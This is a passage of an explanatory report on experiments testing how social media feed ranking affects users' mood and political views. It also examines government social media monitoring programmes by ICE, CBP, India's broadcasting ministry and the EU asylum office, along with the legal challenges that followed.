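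The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned the reordered feed, which added about three seconds to the loading time when someone first opened it.

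The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. The researchers "didn't remove anything", as Chenyan Jia, one of them, told Northeastern University, but the second experiment inserted posts from other participants' feeds.

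The table gives the changes relative to the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a two-degree change in warmth equals about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Feelings of calm and excitement did not change. In the final survey, taken the day after the experiment, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable. That survey asked about emotions over the previous week, so it may also have been less sensitive than a question that appeared next to the posts.

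About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics, so people who mostly watch cooking videos on a phone might react differently.

### Longer experiments and null results

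A week of changes to a feed may alter people's anger while they scroll. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six months of changes would alter the general well-being of 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit and X on computers. A browser extension gave each person either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible outlets.

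Across all five, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Well-being showed no detectable effect, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the fall in hostility is similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

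X's own algorithm seems to affect opinions more than mood. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their subjective well-being and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

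People's political attitudes did not move back when they switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election detected no change in political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm might already have influenced users before the researchers switched it off.

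### What is known about short videos

The most direct evidence on mood and short videos comes from a 2023 experiment with students at the University of Missouri. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, found that watching political videos increased negative emotions but had no apparent effect on political attitudes. For a week, students watched Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or non-political videos in addition to their usual viewing, according to an interview with Landgrave in Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine, *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026). Both political groups reported more sadness, anxiety and anger than the group that watched non-political videos.

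The third group mostly watched animal videos, which may have cheered them up and accounted for some of the difference. A comparison with the students' normal feeds could have produced a smaller effect. The participants were also political science students, who may care more about politics than most TikTok users.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and paid some of them to answer quizzes about the videos. Compared with people who followed non-political creators, the paid groups moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left. This is evidence that videos can shift opinions over several months, but the researchers chose the creators and paid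 for attention, which a recommender can't do.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changed the emotional mix of real users' TikTok or Douyin feeds and then asked them how they felt. Such an experiment would be technically possible, at least on a computer. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes an extension that hid randomly chosen videos from people's own TikTok feeds during a 30-minute study, and a similar tool could hide sad videos instead.

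### What audits of TikTok can show

Most outside research on TikTok's recommender uses audits. Researchers open accounts, have a person or program use them according to a script, and record what the app shows.

In *Algorithm Manipulation*, a study for the Polish research institute NASK, Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026) used six new accounts to examine China's image on TikTok. From July to October 2025 they entered six search terms in Polish twice a week and sorted the first 20 results by attitude to China. They collected 9,593 results.

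| Search term | Pro-China | Critical | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 1% | 40% | 14% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 34% | under 1% | 30% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 10% | 0% | 89% |

Krzyśpiak and colleagues conclude that a typical Polish user who searched for sensitive Chinese topics would get "overwhelmingly pro-Chinese" results. Their figures don't support this. About a quarter of all results were pro-China, and only slightly fewer were critical. The results for Xinjiang and Tibet lean heavily towards Beijing, but a travel video could count as pro-China because it showed a Chinese flag or used a patriotic song.

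The study also can't show why these videos appeared. Searches for re-education camps returned many videos about medicine and weight loss. TikTok might have been hiding videos about the topic, or it might have had few in Polish and filled the list with loose matches. Comparing these results with searches for an equally obscure subject unrelated to China would help separate the two explanations. Krzyśpiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the algorithm's influence from that of the many propaganda channels on the platform. Yet they suggest that TikTok may have left up criticism of the Tiananmen massacre to look impartial, and if both hiding and showing criticism count as signs of manipulation, no result could be evidence against it.

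This audit tested search results, but *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the feed with 323 automated experiments. According to the team's own write-up, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, each TikTok account first played up to 400 videos aligned with one party and then scrolled for six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did.

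The difference in tone is more relevant to mood. Attacks on their own party made up 14.2% of the videos shown to the Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those shown to the Republican accounts. Likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not fully explain the partisan skew, but the researchers say they can't tell whether it came from deliberate design or from how the recommender responded to the videos available.

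Chance also makes audits hard to interpret. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared control accounts that behaved identically and found that their feeds shared only 11% of their videos on average. A difference between two accounts' feeds may therefore be largely due to chance. Even a well-run audit can also go out of date when the recommender changes.

An audit cannot measure an effect on viewers either. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), researchers programmed 30 accounts to search TikTok for mental health content and then linger on such videos or skip them. This can show what the app serves to someone who dwells on distress, but not whether the videos worsen that person's mood. Real users also behave differently from programmed accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), another TikTok audit, points out that they like, share and comment, follow creators, and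 may come across something they enjoy while trying to avoid something else.

### From small shifts to steering a country

To steer the public mood through a feed, a state would need to control the recommender. The effects found in these experiments would also have to last, survive people's reactions to the change, and alter what people do.

The evidence of government control over feeds is strongest for China, whose rules require platforms to promote approved content. Elsewhere, a government would usually need a platform's cooperation to control its feeds, and the TikTok audits don't show that the Chinese government has that cooperation for feeds in Poland or the United States. A state that can only upload videos depends on the platform's recommender to show them to users.

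Whether effects last determines whether small changes add up. In a simple model, a feed pushes mood by a fixed amount each week and some fraction of the previous week's shift carries over:

long-run shift = weekly push / (1 − fraction carried over)

A weekly push of 0.02 standard deviations produces a long-run shift of 0.02 if nothing carries over from one week to the next, 0.04 if half does and 0.4 if 95% does. The available evidence suggests that the shift is near the low end of this range. Piccardi and colleagues could not detect changes in anger or sadness after their experiment, and Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being after months of altered feeds. But neither team tried to make people as cheerful or as miserable as possible, and both could change only what people saw on computers. Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in emotion, because the accounts people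 follow can keep influencing their opinions.

Users' reactions could weaken the effect of a changed feed or alter its direction. The Facebook users posted less when their feeds became less emotional, and people in the six-month experiment liked their new feeds slightly less. In the experiment with video creators, participants paid to follow non-political creators became more conservative, probably because they spent more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. But most of the X users did not notice that their feeds had been reordered, so a state might avoid an open backlash. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators might also adapt and strengthen the effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, but an experiment on a sample of users cannot test this.

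The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Chmel and colleagues found that following progressive creators shifted donations from conservative to liberal causes by about 10 percentage points, but found no effect on voter registration, turnout or attendance at protests. These were effects of political content, and changes in mood alone may have less effect. The students in Missouri, for example, became sadder and angrier without changing their political views.

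Steering a country's mood for years therefore looks much harder than the size of the audience suggests. Keeping people at home on the day of a protest is easier, because the effect only has to last a day. Even then, a government would probably achieve more by hiding the post that gives the protest's time and place than by filling the feed with cheerful videos.

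## US immigration agencies and the classification of critical posts

Some US agencies pay contractors to watch what people post, though US agencies can't order platforms to promote approved content, as Chinese regulators can. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, sought contractors to monitor public posts in real time and report daily on "negative references to ICE". The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported this on 1 December 2026 in *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*.

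### What ICE wanted contractors to do

The central document is a 36-page statement of work from May 2025 by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. According to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026), contractors would sort posts about ICE into positive, neutral and negative. They could also take screenshots, use facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. They would have to file reports even when they had nothing to report.

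An earlier, undated version from ICE, which The Intercept reported on in February 2025, sets out the work in more detail:

1. Search social media, forums, news and the dark web by keyword and location, and send automatic alerts.
2. Label the sentiment of posts and chart it by time of day, week and month.
3. When someone makes a threat, check their earlier posts for "a proclivity for violence", connect their accounts and find out where they are.
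4. Within 24 hours, report whatever is available on the person, such as their Social Security number, addresses, vehicle registration, criminal history and possible relatives.

The contractor would do this to protect at least 12 senior leaders, 100 "targets" among ICE's general staff and buildings, and 15 specific employees, operations or sites. (The "targets" are people and places ICE wants protected, not its critics.)

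On paper, only people who make threats are investigated in detail, while ordinary critics add to a total. But that total comes first in the list of statistics ICE wanted, ahead of threats against its leaders. The contractor also had to identify people whose language might lead to violence and had reached "a level of concern", a term the document doesn't define. It also had to look for possible "disruptions" to ICE operations, which could include a peaceful protest or a neighbour's warning about a raid.

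Some requirements conflict with the limits in the same document. The contractor may not enter restricted sites or get around access controls, yet it must supply the content of deleted messages and find out which websites a person visited before making a threat. It could recover deleted posts only if it had saved copies before anyone knew which ones would matter. Browsing histories aren't public, though a contractor might try to buy them from a data broker.

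### Authority, solicitation, contract and use

Like the Chinese tenders, the May 2025 document shows only what an agency wanted to buy. News reports have nonetheless described it as giving contractors authority to do all this, so it helps to separate the evidence by stage.

| Stage | Main evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Privacy assessment, August 2025 | ICE approved continuous monitoring by two of its units |
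| Solicitation | Work statement and notice, May and June 2025 | ICE was looking for a contractor |
| Contract | Barbaricum, 2020 to 2025; Zignal Labs licences, 2025 | ICE bought a monitoring service and a monitoring tool |
| Use | Invoices, a written warning, subpoenas | Contractors did some monitoring, and the government pursued some critics |

The privacy assessment assigns the monitoring to Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility. Federal law requires agencies to assess systems that collect personal information, but an assessment doesn't give them legal power. DHS's *DPIAC Social Media*, an old set of slides, acknowledges that no law explicitly authorises the department's use of social media and adds that each use must serve an agency's existing mission. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE's sister agency, had already published an assessment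 for a similar programme, according to *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019).

The solicitation was for a replacement contract. HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* (2025) lists ICE's forecast of an award worth $5 million to $10 million around July 2025. SAM Daily's *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025) shows that on 4 June ICE invited small businesses to describe their abilities, as part of its market research. Neither record lists a winner.

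The earlier contract is better documented. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 70CMSW20C00000001* shows that Barbaricum, a Washington defence and intelligence contractor, received $6.0 million for work between March 2020 and September 2025. From 2020 to 2024, it billed hours equal to 1.9 to 3.6 full-time staff a year. A team that small could have read only a tiny fraction of social media, so it must have relied on software and keywords to choose what to look at. Federal Compass' *ICE Office of Professional Responsibility Awarded Contracts* also lists a separate 30-day order from ICE to Barbaricum for the same kind of service.

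ICE has since bought more powerful software. A five-year contract made public in September 2025 provides licences for software from Zignal Labs, which advertises that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). That figure covers all of Zignal's clients and doesn't show how many posts ICE searches or whether ICE uses the software to count criticism.

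Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, is the clearest recent case of action against an individual. In June 2026 two ICE agents approached her while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post that named the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. Maxwell reports that she has not been charged. There is no public evidence that the monitoring programme found her post. Somebody could have reported it, or an agent could have seen it by chance.

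ICE was using social media against critics before this programme began. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes how ICE followed the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and used social media to locate members for arrest and compile dossiers on them.

### How far the programme reaches into video

The Monitor's article lists nine platforms: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. These are only examples, and the plan covers "all social media activities", so TikTok and YouTube could also be monitored. The earlier version of the work statement mentions YouTube twice. It also mentions Vine, a short-video app that closed in 2017, which suggests that staff had reused an old list.

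A different ICE plan does name TikTok, along with YouTube, as Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) discusses. The agency circulated the draft, called *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract*, in October 2025. Its purpose was to find people to deport rather than to protect staff. This too was only a request for information from companies, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) records.

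Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat carry many short videos, so contractors could collect clips, captions and comments there. The earlier work statement includes facial recognition to identify people but nothing to detect emotion in faces, voices or soundtracks, so a contractor could meet the sentiment requirement by analysing text alone.

### CBP's emotion detection tool

CBP has bought software that detects specific emotions as well as positive, neutral and negative sentiment. In August 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that the agency was using Fivecast ONYX, a product of an Australian company. The article, *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect "Sentiment and Emotion"*, drew on documents that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had obtained. Fivecast's marketing material showed charts of a target's anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time, with peaks of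 anger and disgust in early 2020.

Many people were angry about many things in early 2020, as the pandemic began. A chart of one person's anger doesn't show what they were angry about, and an officer who already suspected them might easily read it as a sign of danger. Little has emerged since about how CBP uses these scores, and nobody appears to have published a test of their accuracy. The documents show that CBP had a tool with this feature, but not that an emotion score ever led officers to stop or question anyone.

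ICE may want something similar. Hopkins (2026), in *WARNING*, a newsletter critical of the programme, reports that the May 2025 work statement calls for tracking the emotions in posts as well as their sentiment. Maxwell mentions only the three-way sorting.

### Hostile tone, opposition and threats

ICE says the programme is for safety. The earlier work statement describes two years of increasing threats, many of them online, followed by physical attacks on ICE buildings and employees' homes. The danger is real, and in September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE field office in Dallas, killing two detainees. Investigators found notes at his home about wanting to terrorise ICE agents, but these were handwritten, so a count of public posts would not have included them.

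Whether sentiment helps to find threats is a separate question. The table sorts six posts by tone, stance towards ICE and whether they seem to threaten someone. The first five are invented. A Bluesky user wrote the sixth after an ICE-related shooting in New York, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

| Post | Tone | Stance towards ICE | Threat? |
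|---|---|---|---|
| "They took my neighbour on Tuesday. I can't stop crying." | Negative | Unstated | No |
| "I respectfully urge Congress to abolish ICE this year." | Neutral | Against | No |
| "Furious that ICE let a trafficker walk free. Arrest more of them!" | Negative | For | No |
| "Wrong house again. What a pathetic bunch of clowns." | Negative | Against | No |
| "Have a lovely evening, Officer Daniels. I know when you get home." | Positive | Unstated | Probably |
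| "Burn ICE to the ground. Burn DHS to the ground. Salt the earth." | Negative | Against | Probably not |

A filter for negative tone would flag four of these posts, including one from a supporter, but miss the most threatening one. A filter for opposition would also miss that threat, and it would flag the polite petitioner's post.

The Bluesky post is the hardest to classify. Taken literally, it calls for arson, but "burn it to the ground" is a common way to demand that an institution be abolished. US courts look at context in such cases. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a man had said at a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first person he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court treated this as political exaggeration. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that the government can't punish someone for a threat unless they at least consciously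 disregarded a substantial risk that others would take their words as threatening violence. Sentiment scores don't measure whether a writer disregarded that risk.

Scale makes the problem worse. Suppose a contractor collects 100,000 posts about ICE in a day. Half are negative, and ten are real threats, eight of which sound negative. Someone reading all the negative posts would find one threat in every 6,250. At 30 seconds per post, this would take about 417 hours a day, far more than Barbaricum's small team could have done.

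A contractor could instead ask a language model whether each post threatens violence, and have staff read the likeliest ones. The model would make mistakes, but it would screen for threats rather than negative references. A search for the time and place of a protest would give better notice of a crowd gathering outside an office than a jump in negative references, which ICE could defend as a useful warning of trouble, and most people who join a protest do not threaten anyone.

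A monitoring programme can be narrower than ICE's. Under a tender listed by BidNet Direct, apparently from Colorado's Department of State, a contractor would watch TikTok, X and other sites for threats to the Secretary of State, the Secretary's family and other named people, and report daily on "potential threats of violence or injury". ICE's version also includes a running total of criticism, which is a better measure of the agency's unpopularity than of danger.

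### The First Amendment and the problem of proving harm

The First Amendment protects angry and insulting criticism of the government, and most such criticism would count as a negative reference to ICE. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* quotes Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the center, as saying the agency seems to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people whose views it dislikes. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, told the Monitor that threats to agents don't justify "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information".

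The government can reasonably argue that reading a public post takes nothing from the person who wrote it and forbids nothing, just as a police officer can read a protester's placard without a warrant. The strongest objection is that ICE wants to do much more than read posts. It also wants to look up the writer's relatives, find what the writer said years ago and estimate their psychology, which a protester wouldn't expect from an officer who reads a placard. ICE can also arrest people, and a critic who isn't a citizen has more to fear from it than most. The privacy assessment lists two ways to avoid monitoring, limiting who can see one's posts or not posting at all, but someone who wants to criticise ICE in public would lose their audience either way.

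A legal challenge to surveillance can fail, even if the argument is good, when the plaintiff can't show harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against people who objected to the Army's collection of information on civilian political activity. It held that feeling chilled by the existence of a surveillance programme is not enough, and that plaintiffs must show a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their calls. Harm from ICE's programme is especially hard to prove because the agency will not directly notify people whose information it captures.

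Two current lawsuits try to get past this obstacle, though neither directly challenges the staff protection programme.

In the first case, three labour unions are suing over the surveillance of noncitizens' speech online. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal district court refused the government's request to dismiss the case. Femia works at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the unions. The ruling doesn't decide whether the surveillance is unlawful. A court considering such a request generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and the unions will still have to prove theirs.

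The ACLU represents four users, including the author of the "Burn ICE" post, in a case about attempts to identify anonymous critics. It says that government lawyers have issued dozens of grand jury subpoenas to companies such as Meta, Bluesky and X, and it calls the investigation a "bad-faith fishing expedition", according to ABC News. The government has until 14 December to respond in writing, and Judge James Boasberg has scheduled a hearing for 6 January 2027. These plaintiffs can describe their harm more easily than people who only suspect that someone is reading their posts, because a subpoena can reveal who they are. The subpoenas don't show that a sentiment classifier picked out their accounts.

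### Does surveillance silence people?

Research on chilling effects could help plaintiffs show that surveillance changes behaviour. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used 32 months of data to compare views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by about 20% after the revelations, and the earlier upward trend turned downwards. The study measured behaviour rather than stated intentions. But it had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard the news, so waning interest in terrorism could explain part of the fall. It also covered only reading, and people may be more or less cautious about posting.

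In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker took a similar approach to web searches, using Google Trends data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that people had rated for sensitivity. After the revelations, searches fell for terms that the raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. Comparing sensitive terms with ordinary ones makes it less likely that a general change in search habits caused the result.

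An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some of 255 participants about government monitoring, showed everyone an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq, and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them, mainly among those who thought the surveillance was justified. This fits the worry that surveillance discourages critics of a popular policy from speaking. But participants only reported what they would do, the experiment covered one subject, and the result depended on a combination of attitudes in a fairly small sample.

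The shares are larger when people are asked directly. In a 2017 survey by Penney of more than 1,200 American internet users, about 62% said that government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. The respondents came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, and answers to hypothetical questions can exaggerate how much people actually change their behavior.

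Surveillance followed by punishment doesn't always silence the public. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, analysed more than 300 million tweets around the imprisonment of well-known Saudis. Those who had been imprisoned stopped dissenting online, but their followers criticised the rulers more than before. Saudi Arabia punishes dissent far more harshly than the United States does, and the arrests of these famous people attracted attention, whereas quiet monitoring might give people less to rally around.

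Together, the studies make it likely that some people hold back when they know the government is watching, but they can't show how many Americans have stayed silent about ICE. Researchers could estimate that by comparing posts by noncitizens and citizens before and after publicity about the programme, although they would need a way to identify the noncitizens without building the list those people fear.

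People also object to software reading their emotions, whoever uses the result. Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 American adults for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*. Participants regarded emotions as intimate and open to manipulation, and many found emotion recognition invasive and scary and associated it with a loss of control. The interviews help explain why people object, but 13 are too few to show how common these views are. People might also accept some uses, such as offering help to someone in distress, more readily than others.

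### Platform rules against surveillance

Platforms can limit monitoring by cutting off a contractor's data. In October 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published records about Geofeedia, a company that let police search posts by location. Geofeedia had promoted its product as a way to monitor protests and had special access to Facebook, Instagram and Twitter data. According to one of its marketing case studies, Baltimore police ran social media photos through facial recognition during the unrest after Freddie Gray's death and arrested people with outstanding warrants. All three platforms cut off or restricted Geofeedia's access. In March 2017 Facebook and Instagram explicitly told developers not to use the platforms' data to build surveillance tools, and Twitter's rules had a similar ban.

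These rules bind companies that accept them in exchange for data, but not ICE, which is usually not a party to the agreement. A platform has to notice a breach before it can act, and it may be less willing to enforce its terms when it wants good relations with the government.

Contractors that scrape public pages without logging in are harder for platforms to stop than those that use fake accounts, because opening an account means accepting the platform's terms. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prevent Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public posts without logging in. In 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users.

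ICE's earlier statement of work bars contractors from entering restricted sources or interacting with the people whose posts they read, so the obvious method is to scrape public posts. It also requires that searches never reveal any connection with ICE. A platform trying to enforce its ban on surveillance might therefore see an unusual number of page requests without learning that ICE had paid for them.

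## Two monitoring programmes stopped on legal grounds: India and the EU asylum agency

People who challenge surveillance in US courts usually have to show that it harmed them. Challenges in India in 2018 and the European Union in 2019 ended two monitoring programmes without anyone having to prove harm. India's government withdrew its plan while a case was before the Supreme Court, and an EU regulator banned monitoring that had run since 2017.

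### What India's broadcasting ministry wanted

In May 2018 India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sought a company to supply software and staff for a Social Media Communication Hub. Broadcast Engineering Consultants India Limited (BECIL), a state-owned company, had issued the tender on the ministry's behalf, according to Deccan Herald. NDTV (2018) reported that a team of at least 20 would monitor Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn, internet forums and email. The team would analyse sentiment, identify fake news and distribute information for the government. The hub would have covered video because it included YouTube, although its sentiment analysis could have relied on titles and comments.

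BloombergQuint's *India to Intensify Scrutiny of Citizens’ Social Media, Emails* quotes the tender. The ministry wanted to be able to monitor individual accounts and keep archives of past conversations. It suggested "predictive modeling" to forecast events, including the effect of headlines in foreign publications such as the New York Times. It also asked "how could the public perception be molded in positive manner for the country" and "how could nationalistic feelings be inculcated in the masses".

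This tender was unusually ambitious, since most of the Chinese tenders concerned the buyer's own reputation. Software could have measured how people reacted to a headline after it appeared, but predicting how a country will react to a headline before it is written is much harder. The questions about nationalism are in effect requests for a propaganda strategy.

In *Selection of agency at Social Media Communication Hub* (2015), BECIL sought an agency to run an earlier hub of the same name around the clock from January 2016, with all its data archived on a central server. The contract was to last a year, with a possible two-year extension.

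### The petition and the withdrawal

Mahua Moitra, a state legislator from the opposition Trinamool Congress party, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the 2018 plan. She alleged that the government would use the hub to build a "360 degree profile" of people who make "noise" about important issues, according to LatestLaws (2018). Freedom House's *India* notes that the court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in August 2017, which helped her case.

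On 13 July 2018 the judges asked the government to respond. The legal news site LiveLaw quotes them as saying that the government seemed to want to tap WhatsApp messages and that this would be "like creating a surveillance state". exchange4media's *Social Media Communications Hub proposal withdrawn* attributes the remark to Justice D.Y. Chandrachud and has him say only that India will be moving towards a surveillance state if the government starts tapping WhatsApp messages. The condition matters because reading private messages is far more intrusive than collecting public posts. NDTV's list of platforms included email but not WhatsApp. The minister, Rajyavardhan Rathore, told parliament that his ministry had no proposal to control social media.

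The government had planned to open the bids on 20 August. On 3 August the Attorney General, K.K. Venugopal, told the court that the government was withdrawing the plan and would completely review its social media policy, NDTV reported. He added that the petition no longer served any purpose, according to Deccan Herald. The court closed the case without deciding whether the hub would have been lawful.

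### What Indian public bodies have sought since

In *Selection of agency for Social Media Communication HUB*, BECIL invited agencies to run a hub of the same name for another client, the Election Commission of India, which organises national and state elections.

In May 2020 BECIL issued another tender on behalf of the broadcasting ministry, this time for tools to detect disinformation. Inc42, which covers Indian technology companies, reports that the winning firms would have to identify the "key influencers" behind the disinformation and their locations. The ministry was also concerned about TikTok, which India banned the following month. Tracing a false rumour is easier to defend than profiling outspoken users, but it requires much the same ability to follow individual accounts.

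More recent buyers include the Reserve Bank of India. It issued its *RFP for Media Monitoring (including Social Media) and Analysis Service* (2025) and, within months, its *Request for Proposal for Selection of Social Media Monitoring and Analysis Service* (2025), which had bids due that August. A central bank has an obvious reason to watch for rumours about a failing bank, and it could do so without profiling anybody.

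NISG's *Empanelment Invitation 2026* (2026) comes closer to the 2018 plan. NISG, the National Institute for Smart Government, helps public bodies with technology projects. It wanted agencies that could provide "sentiment tracking across platforms", run a client's official accounts and produce short videos for them. The same contractor would therefore measure the public's reaction and try to improve it.

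BECIL is assembling a nationwide pool of agencies to handle social media work for ministries and other public bodies, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *BECIL hunts for partners to manage govt clients’ SM projects* (2026). Much of this work is ordinary publicity. Like the Chinese and American tenders, these documents show what public bodies asked for. None is known to combine profiles, predictions and persuasion as the 2018 plan did.

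### What the EU asylum office collected

The European Asylum Support Office (EASO), based in Malta, helped EU countries run their asylum systems. From 2017 its staff searched social media and wrote reports on migration routes, smugglers' offers and what migrants were saying about asylum in Europe. EASO (2019), the office's official record of the work, says the reports covered "changes in sentiment" among potential asylum seekers, smugglers, document dealers and migrant communities abroad.

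Staff looked at posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter in 12 languages, including Arabic, Pashto, Hausa and French. They could see usernames, locations, opinions, images and videos, and sometimes a person's age, gender or nationality. They did most of this work manually, searching with combinations of keywords, many of them slang, and translating the posts in their heads as they read. The office's assessment of the privacy risks named no monitoring software, so "sentiment" probably meant an analyst's impression.

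The reports went to authorities in 28 countries, to EU bodies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, and to four international organisations, including Interpol.

EASO had no data protection officer until late 2018. That December, the officer consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. After months of calls, meetings and requests for documents, the EDPS temporarily banned the monitoring. EASO dates the ban to 30 September 2019. The EDPS's *Social media monitoring reports* (2019) dates the letter explaining it to 14 November.

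### Did any law allow it?

A public body in the EU needs a legal basis for using personal data, which here means a law giving it a task that requires the data. It isn't enough that the posts are public or that other authorities find the reports useful. In *Formal consultation on EASO’s social media monitoring reports (case 2018-1083)*, Wiewiórowski (2019), then the EDPS's assistant supervisor, rejected all the provisions EASO had cited as a legal basis. The table lists the main ones.

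| Provision | What it allowed | Why it didn't cover the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(3) | Analysing data on a sudden arrival of large numbers of people | The monitoring was permanent |
| Article 9(1) | Gathering information from governments, the UN refugee agency and other relevant organisations | It did not mention social media |
| Article 11 | Building databases on asylum law and gathering information on certain applications | Tracking a group's sentiment is a different task |
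| Article 2(2) | Supporting countries under particular pressure | It applied only under conditions set elsewhere in the law |
| Draft of a new law | Analysing information from governments and similar bodies | It was not yet in force and did not mention social media |

Collecting information on smuggling and human trafficking also fell outside the office's mandate, so Wiewiórowski's objection would have applied even to software that labelled every post correctly.

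India has a similar requirement. Under the lead opinion in the 2017 privacy judgment, a state intrusion on privacy must rest on a law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. A tender is not a law, and coverage of Moitra's case mentions no statute that authorised the hub. The plan might well have failed the first of these tests, but the government withdrew it, so the court never had to decide.

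### Necessity and proportionality

A measure is necessary if a public body could not achieve its aim with less data or a less intrusive method, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion. A necessary measure can still be disproportionate. For example, fingerprinting a whole town might be the only way to catch a bicycle thief, but it would be excessive.

Because EASO had no legal basis, Wiewiórowski did not need to reach a final view on either test, but he raised serious doubts. EASO had rated the monitoring's necessity at three on a scale where four meant "imperative". One sample report said that Arabic speakers had discussed "a European version of Islam". Somebody must have read posts about people's religious beliefs to write that, and the report did not explain why. Another gave a precise figure of 195 Nigerians who had returned home from Libya, although social media posts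 are often inaccurate.

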